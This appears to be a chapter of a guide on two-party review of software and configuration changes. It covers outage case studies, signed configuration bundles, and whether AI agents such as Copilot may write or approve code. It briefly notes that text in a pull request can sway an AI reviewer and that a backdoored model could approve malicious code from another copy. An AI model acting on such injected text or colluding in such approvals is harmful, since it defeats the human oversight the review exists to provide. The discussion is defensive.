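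*A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's account of faults in August and September 2025, shows how much serving software can affect a model without any change to its weights or prompt.

The first fault was in routing. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic sent far more requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

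A misconfiguration on August 25 caused the second fault, in which Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic reversed that change on September 2.

The third was harder to foresee. Engineers had corrected a problem in the code that selects each word, so they removed an older workaround for it. The workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug that sometimes made the selection completely wrong. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations had run beforehand and whether debugging tools were on.

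A second reviewer might have caught the misconfiguration, although Anthropic did not publish the setting or say whether anyone had reviewed it. The August 29 change would probably have looked harmless to a reviewer who didn't know about the existing routing error. In the third case, a reviewer would have seen that the engineers had a good reason to delete a workaround. Anthropic's tests and trial releases to small groups also missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company promised to use more sensitive tests and to run them continuously on its production systems.

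Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a comparable failure on November 18, 2025. Its software used a regularly updated file to recognise automated visitors. The outage unfolded as follows, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* and BTW Media:

1. Engineers changed the permissions on a database.
2. A query that helped generate the file now returned duplicate rows, because it did not specify which database to read.
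3. The file grew to about twice its expected size and spread across the network.
4. The program that read the file crashed and took the software that handles websites' traffic down with it.

InfoQ (2026) reports that this disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. On December 5, another rapid configuration change affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for 25 minutes.

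A reviewer of the permissions change would have needed to know about a query elsewhere in the system. Nobody could have reviewed every new version of the file either, because a program generated it. For files like this, two people can instead approve the program and limits on the file, such as a maximum size. The servers can then reject any file outside those limits and keep using the last good one. Releasing the file to a few servers first also reduces the damage from errors that the limits miss. Cloudflare adopted staged releases for configuration, and its *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that the work was complete.

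### Configuration as code

A company can bring settings under two-party review by storing them as files in a repository, a practice called configuration as code. This enforces review only if the servers accept settings from nowhere else, so the company must give only the deployment service write access to the live settings.

Suppose the company where Farah and Goran work has released its customer-support model. The system prompt prohibits the model from offering refunds, but Farah wants it to offer refunds of up to $50.

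1. Farah edits the prompt file and opens a pull request.
2. A test program displays the complete prompt before and after the edit, along with the model's answers to 200 stored questions under each version.
3. Goran reads both and approves the change.
4. The pipeline combines the prompt with all the other settings into a bundle and signs its hash.
5. Each server calculates the hash of the bundle before loading it. If the hash does not match the signed one, the server keeps the previous bundle.
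6. The new prompt handles 1% of conversations at first, then the rest if nothing looks wrong.

The signed hash covers everything that can affect an answer and that the company controls:

*c* = H(H(model), H(prompt), H(sampling), H(routing), H(filters), H(flags))

The method is the same as in the earlier scheme for training runs. Hashing the whole set together matters because settings can interact. Twenty on-off flags have more than a million combinations, and two changes that are each safe alone may be unsafe together. With a single hash, the servers can run only combinations that two people approved as a whole. The reviewers might still approve a bad combination, since the tests cover few cases. If a new prompt caused a harmful answer once in 1,000 conversations, a test of 200 representative questions would have only about an 18% chance of revealing it.

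A check at loading time does not detect later changes, so each server should report the hash of its current settings to a separate monitor every minute or so. The monitor raises an alert if the hash isn't on the approved list, which indicates drift, a difference between the running and approved states. Someone who fully controlled a server could make it report a false hash, so the monitor should also send test questions from outside and compare the answers with expected ones.

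System prompts complicate these checks because they are often templates. xAI's GitHub page lists its prompts as files in a template language, and Grok's prompt in 2024 began with the user's name, handle and location. The finished text differs between users, so it has no single correct hash. A company can solve this by replacing the variable parts with fixed placeholders just before the text reaches the model, then hashing the result.

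In July 2025, a hash of xAI's published prompt file could have matched while other code added the old instructions afterwards. A check on the finished prompt would have found the extra lines and rejected the prompt. It would not have stopped the prompt injection of August 2026 if the malicious text was in a variable part of the prompt, which nobody can approve beforehand. Developers also need defenses that keep the model from treating outsiders' text as instructions.

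Two-party review also offers limited protection against a company's owner. After the July incident, House Democrats asked whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the version of Grok intended for the Pentagon, Jewish Insider reports. Removing the owner's write access would prevent the owner from making a change alone. An owner could still order two employees to approve a change, but they would have a chance to refuse, and the review would leave a record of who agreed.

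### Urgent fixes

Requiring approval can delay a repair while a chatbot is giving dangerous answers. How much this matters depends on how long the rest of the response takes. A ten-minute wait for a second person would have lengthened xAI's 16-hour incident in July 2025 by about 1%. Anthropic took 30 days to deploy its first fix for the routing fault, mostly because it had trouble finding the cause. A ten-minute wait would have lengthened Cloudflare's 25-minute outage in December by 40%.

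A company can reduce the delay by approving a few emergency actions in advance. One person could then switch the chatbot off or restore the previous approved bundle. For any other change, the company could keep two people on call to approve it within minutes.

The advance approval should name the exact actions one person may take. It should not cover every change that restricts the model, because the February edit to Grok's prompt was also a restriction. Even a return to the previous bundle needs limits, because an older one may lack a filter that the company added after an earlier attack.

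If nobody else can be reached, a "break glass" procedure can let one person act alone, as the emergency override in Google's deployment check does. The system should then undo the change after, say, an hour unless a second person approves it. An attacker could still do harm during that hour.

Urgency is also a poor reason to skip staged release. Cloudflare's two changes in 2025 were meant to improve security or bot detection, but they caused outages because they reached the whole network almost at once. Moving to safer procedures can also cause outages, as happened at Cloudflare in February 2026 while it was replacing a manual process with an automated one as part of the same safety program. An AI developer moving its prompts out of a console could first run the new checks in a mode that only records violations, as Google did with its deployment check. It could remove the console's write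 access once legitimate changes pass.

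## AI agents as authors and approvers of code, 2025 to 2026

In most of the examples so far, people wrote and approved the changes. Since 2025, AI agents, which use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, have written a growing share of the code that developers propose. Some companies also let agents approve code. A company that requires two-party review therefore has to decide whether an agent can be one of the two parties.

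### One party or two

Suppose Chloe, at the login company, asks an agent to shorten sessions to 30 minutes. The agent writes the change and opens a pull request, which Chloe approves. Two identities took part, but only one of them is human. Chloe's review is a check on the agent if it malfunctions or an attacker controls it. But the agent is no check on Chloe if she is malicious or someone has stolen her account, because whoever controls her account chooses the agent's instructions and can keep asking until it produces the code they want. This arrangement therefore doesn't meet the goal of two-party review, which has to stop both kinds of attack.

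Asking for a change is also different from agreeing to the code that makes it, because many edits would satisfy Chloe's request and some would do other things as well. She agrees to the code only when she has read and accepted the final version. The table counts humans on that basis.

| Who asked for the change | Who wrote it | Who approved it | Humans who agreed to the final code |
|---|---|---|---|
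| Chloe | Chloe | Dev | 2 |
| Chloe | Agent with its own account | Chloe | 1 |
| Chloe | Agent with its own account | Dev | 1, or 2 if Chloe also reads the code |
| Chloe | Agent using Chloe's account | Dev | 1, or 2 if Chloe also reads the code |
| Dev | Dev | Agent using Chloe's account | 1 |
| Chloe | Agent with its own account | AI reviewer | 0, or 1 if Chloe reads the code |

When an agent uses Chloe's account, the platform records two people whether or not she has read anything. If the agent approves Dev's change from her account, Chloe may not know about the approval.

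Agents often work under people's accounts. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of pull requests at a software company, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) excluded those from accounts they identified as bots. The company had labelled 30.2% of the remaining 196,212 pull requests as written by AI. At the startup Manji studied, agents also used the technical lead's account.

The platform treats every action from a person's account as that person's own, even when an agent took it. A company can correct this by giving each agent its own account, without the right to approve, and by keeping people's credentials out of the agents' reach. Signed approvals would also help if the reviewer's key were on a hardware device that must be touched to sign.

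### GitHub's changing answer

GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, includes an agent that writes code and opens pull requests, and a separate reviewer that comments on them. GitHub has changed its rules for both.

In June 2025, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, people who had assigned a task to Copilot could not approve the resulting pull request if the repository required approvals. By May 2026, GitHub let them approve it but did not count the approval. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* gives the same rule, that another reviewer must approve before the merge. GitHub thus treats the person who asked for the code much like its author, so that person cannot merge Copilot's work alone.

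This rule covers Copilot's pull requests. If Chloe directs another vendor's agent that has its own bot account, GitHub may treat the agent's pull request as an ordinary one from a bot and let her approve it. The login company had the same gap with its library-update bot and can close this one the same way, by requiring two approvals for changes that bots propose.

Copilot's reviews did not originally count toward required approvals. As late as June 2026, GitHub stated that Copilot left only comments, not approvals or requests for changes, so its reviews could neither satisfy the approval requirement nor block a merge. On September 1, 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced a public preview in which administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the requirement as a human reviewer's does.

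Copilot approvals are off by default. An enterprise can keep them off everywhere or leave the decision to its organisations, which can leave it to each repository's administrators. Repository administrators can also limit the file paths that Copilot may approve. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, just as they cancel a person's when dismissal of stale approvals is on. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment does not affect merging unless an administrator has turned approvals on.

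If the login company required one approval and let Copilot supply it, Chloe could write and merge a change without any other human seeing it. If Copilot had also written the change, code that no human has read might reach `main`. GitHub now gives pull requests from Copilot's own agent a full Copilot review, and its announcement of the approval feature does not exclude those pull requests. An administrator should test whether Copilot can approve its own agent's code before turning approvals on.

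The setting gives administrators another way to act alone. Ben, who administers the repository, could turn on Copilot approvals, merge a change and then turn them off. Turning off Copilot approvals for the whole organisation removes this option from Ben, as moving the ruleset to the organisation level did. For sensitive files, the company can require approval from a team that contains only people. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from a security team for any change to authentication files.

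By default, when Copilot pushes code, GitHub treats it like an outside contributor and holds the workflows until a person approves them. In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* introduced a setting that lets administrators remove this step so that the agent can get its test results sooner. GitHub warns that workflows may have access to secrets. An administrator who uses the setting is trusting the agent's code not to misuse them, and should first restrict valuable credentials to environments that only the protected branch can use.

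### How SLSA would count the same changes

Because SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, an agent's approval cannot count toward Level 4, even if the hosting platform accepts it. SLSA and GitHub can also have different review requirements for code an agent writes. Suppose Copilot opens a pull request at Chloe's request and Dev approves it. If the repository requires one approval, GitHub allows the merge. Under SLSA, Copilot can't be one of the two trusted persons, so Chloe must also review the final version, even though GitHub doesn't count her approval. Requiring two approvals on GitHub instead would be stricter than SLSA, because someone other than Chloe would have to approve the change along with Dev.

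SLSA requires two trusted persons to have agreed to a change. If the agent uploads the same code from Chloe's account, Dev's approval appears to be enough because the platform records Chloe as the uploader and Dev as the reviewer, but the platform has no evidence that Chloe read the code. The company would need a rule that people review whatever their agents upload, which would be hard to enforce.

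SLSA's exemption for trusted robots requires that no single person can influence a robot's identity or code, so it suits a bot with one narrow job better than an agent that takes instructions from whoever is using it. Copilot's reviewer raises a similar difficulty because teams can customise its reviews with instruction files in the repository. A company that relies on those reviews should require a human owner to approve any change to the files.

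### Why companies want agents to approve code

Reviewers at companies that use agents heavily have much more code to read. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covers the filing Anthropic published in October 2026 before its planned stock-market listing. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, and that output per engineer was 45 times its earlier level.

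TecStudio calls this productivity, but the figure measures the amount of code, which may include work of little value. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* made a similar objection to an earlier Anthropic report, which put output per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times its previous level. But the amount of code is what matters for reviewers. If reading a colleague's code once took an hour a week, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take more than a full working week.

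A study by He and colleagues shows how one company coped with a smaller increase. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
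| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that humans approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only to 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mainly with automated review, and near the end of the study it began approving some pull requests automatically. In the table, the share of pull requests that no second human reviewed rises from 11% to 32%. If those percentages apply to the start and end of the growth in volume, the number of such pull requests rose about ninefold.

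AI caused only part of the extra output. He and colleagues estimate that adopting and using AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its previous level, after accounting for changes that affected every developer in the same month. The company was unusually favorable to AI and set no limits on what developers could spend on the tools, so other companies might see smaller gains.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one, and the researchers could not link each fix to the code it corrected. They also did not measure service failures or how hard the code would be to maintain.

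Reversals are an even weaker measure of security. Developers reverse a change after they notice a problem, so a hidden backdoor would count as a success until someone noticed it. A company could lose two-party review completely without affecting this measure until an attacker exploited the gap.

### How many flaws AI reviewers find

The case for AI approval would be stronger if AI reviewers caught nearly everything that people catch. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, using bugs that developers had found and fixed in real projects. For each bug, they gave an AI reviewer the pull request that had introduced it, without saying that it contained a bug. The reviewer succeeded if any of its first five comments identified the bug.

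The public part of the test had 1,000 pull requests from 98 projects. Human reviewers had caught the bug before the merge in half of them and missed it in the rest.

| Model | Bugs that human reviewers had caught | Bugs that had escaped them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall, at an average cost of about $3 per review. The version released about five months earlier found 47.7%. Claude Opus 5's results on the bugs that human reviewers had missed are the best argument for adding an AI reviewer, because they show how much it could add to human review. It also missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, which is an argument against removing those reviewers.

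Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer would together have caught 82.1% of the bugs in their test, compared with 50% for people alone. The researchers built the test with equal numbers of caught and escaped bugs, so the 50% is not an estimate of how often human reviewers succeed. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered yet.

The models did worse on another 800 pull requests from a large company's private code, where scores fell by up to 25.5%. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines alone (23%, compared with 46% in the public projects), so finding them took more knowledge of the rest of the system. The models also did worse on large changes and on pull requests that fixed other bugs. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, but they concluded that AI reviewers are not ready to work alone.

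These were mostly honest mistakes, whereas a malicious author would try to hide a flaw. *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, a 2026 study of AI security reviews, points out that counting how many malicious pull requests a reviewer blocks is also a flawed measure, because a reviewer can block a dangerous change for the wrong reason. The author might then fix the supposed problem and resubmit the change with the real vulnerability still in it. The study's own review system, PRGuard, has to support each block with evidence from the repository. PRGuard also found twelve previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in five real projects, which shows that AI reviewers can find serious flaws that people have missed, though not how many they overlook.

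Text in a proposal can also influence an AI reviewer's verdict, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its survey of recent research.

### False alarms

An AI reviewer that raises too many false alarms uses up the time it was supposed to save, and people may start to ignore it. Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request, but the test could confirm only those about the known bug. The others may have been useful, trivial or wrong.

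Anthropic reported that its engineers marked less than 1% of the findings from its code review tool as incorrect, according to daily.dev's summary, *Code Review for Claude Code*. The same summary reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The first figure probably understates false alarms, because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. The second shows that more pull requests received substantive comments, which is useful only if the comments were worth reading.

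Independent results are less favorable. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but some comments were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close. They also cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews led experts to report more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and did not save them time. Both studies used tools older than Claude Opus 5, so current models may do better.

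The earlier experiments showed that human reviewers also miss many flaws. But even a colleague who misses a flaw makes it harder for Chloe to act alone, because she has to involve someone who might notice or object. An AI reviewer that she controls does not add this obstacle, however good its detection rate.

### Whether a second model is independent

When one copy of Claude reviews a change written by another, it may have the same blind spots, because both copies have the same weights. A model from another company could review the change instead, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this may help less than one would expect.

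They tried combining three reviews of each pull request, with a further agent merging the findings into one list. In one version, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote all three. In the other, the reviews came from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On the bugs that had escaped human reviewers, those three models alone found 49.0%, 47.8% and 46.6%. If each model's misses were independent of the others', the chance that at least one would find a given bug would be:

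1 − (0.510 × 0.522 × 0.534) ≈ 86%

The mixed group found 52.8%, slightly less than the 53.6% that three reviews by the same model found. The merging agent may have discarded some correct findings, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Some bugs seem to be difficult for all of these models. A company therefore can't multiply the models' error rates together, as it could if the reviews were independent.

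This experiment did not test whether a model is more lenient toward code from its own family, and that question remains open. Much of the code was written before AI agents were common, and the researchers did not compare a model's reviews of its own work with its reviews of other code.

Using different models to write and review code also has a security benefit that a test of ordinary bugs would not show. If someone had planted a backdoor in a model during training, every copy would have it, so one copy might approve malicious code written by another. A model from another developer would probably not have the same backdoor. Using different models therefore helps protect the company against a compromised model, but not against Chloe if she can choose, instruct or replace both agents. To guard against her too, the company would have to put the reviewer's model, instructions and permissions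 under two people's control.

### Extra reader, limited approver or replacement

The most cautious position is to use AI as an extra reviewer while still requiring a person to approve the change. GitHub's default settings work this way. GitHub's *The executive's guide*, on combining AI and human review, lists human experience and oversight among the things that have not changed. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* likewise presents the company's product as a way to catch what people overlook. It describes a change that would have stopped a service from authenticating its users, a problem the engineer responsible admitted they would not have caught. The product's reviews generally cost $15 to $25 each, so a company that adds one to every pull request may spend a lot without reducing its human reviewers' work.

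A second position is that an AI reviewer can be the second party for changes that could do little harm. Yang and colleagues consider the evidence strong enough for this only if the changes are also narrow in scope. For anything with serious consequences, they want an accountable human to make the final decision. Similarly, He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may merge without human review. GitHub's path limits make such a policy possible, though customers choose the paths.

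Choosing those paths is difficult because even documentation and test files, the obvious candidates, can hide an attack. The main part of the XZ Utils backdoor was in files that looked like test samples, and SLSA's list of threats includes a harmful program disguised as documentation. A safer rule would also require that the build cannot use the files. The paths should exclude workflows, lists of libraries and the AI reviewer's own instructions, because a small edit to any of them can have large effects.

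The third position is that AI can replace human review altogether. Yang and colleagues call this a "lights-off" software factory, in which AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. They reject it on present evidence. The company that He and colleagues studied moved in this direction for some pull requests, apparently because its reviewers could not keep up.

Cloudflare uses up to seven specialised AI reviewers, and a coordinating agent combines their findings into one review. The system can approve clean code and block merges when it finds serious problems. It has handled tens of thousands of proposed changes. Cloudflare describes the AI review as an initial pass, which suggests that people may still review the code afterwards.

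An AI reviewer that can block changes is much less risky than one that can approve them, because a mistaken block delays the work until a person overrules it, while a mistaken approval may put a flaw into production. To strengthen two-party review with AI, a company can therefore require a passing AI review in addition to a colleague's approval.

### How auditors might treat an AI approval

SLSA is the only standard discussed here that clearly excludes AI agents as approvers. The audit rules were written before agents could plausibly fill that role. Whether an AI approval satisfies the SOC 2 criterion on changes depends largely on how the company has worded its own control. If the login company has told its auditor that "a second engineer approves every pull request", each merge that relied on Copilot's approval is a deviation. The company could rewrite the control to allow an AI reviewer,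 but the auditor would then have to judge whether the new design still meets the criterion.

NIST's optional control on dual authorization would be harder to satisfy with an agent, because both approvers must be accountable. An AI reviewer might have the skill to judge a change, but an agency cannot hold it accountable. The agency could make a person accountable for the agent's approvals, but if that person also wrote the change, the same person is accountable for both roles.

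An auditor who accepted AI approvals in principle would still have to decide how to test them. One test is enough to check the rule that blocks unapproved merges, but not an AI reviewer's judgment, which can differ between two runs on the same code. The vendor may also replace the model. Yang and colleagues found that some newer models detected more bugs overall but missed up to 8.9% of the bugs in cases where an older one had succeeded.

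The auditor would therefore need two kinds of evidence. The log of setting changes would show when AI approvals counted and for which files. To assess the AI reviewer, the company could submit changes with known flaws to a test repository and record how many the reviewer caught, both regularly and whenever the model or its instructions changed.
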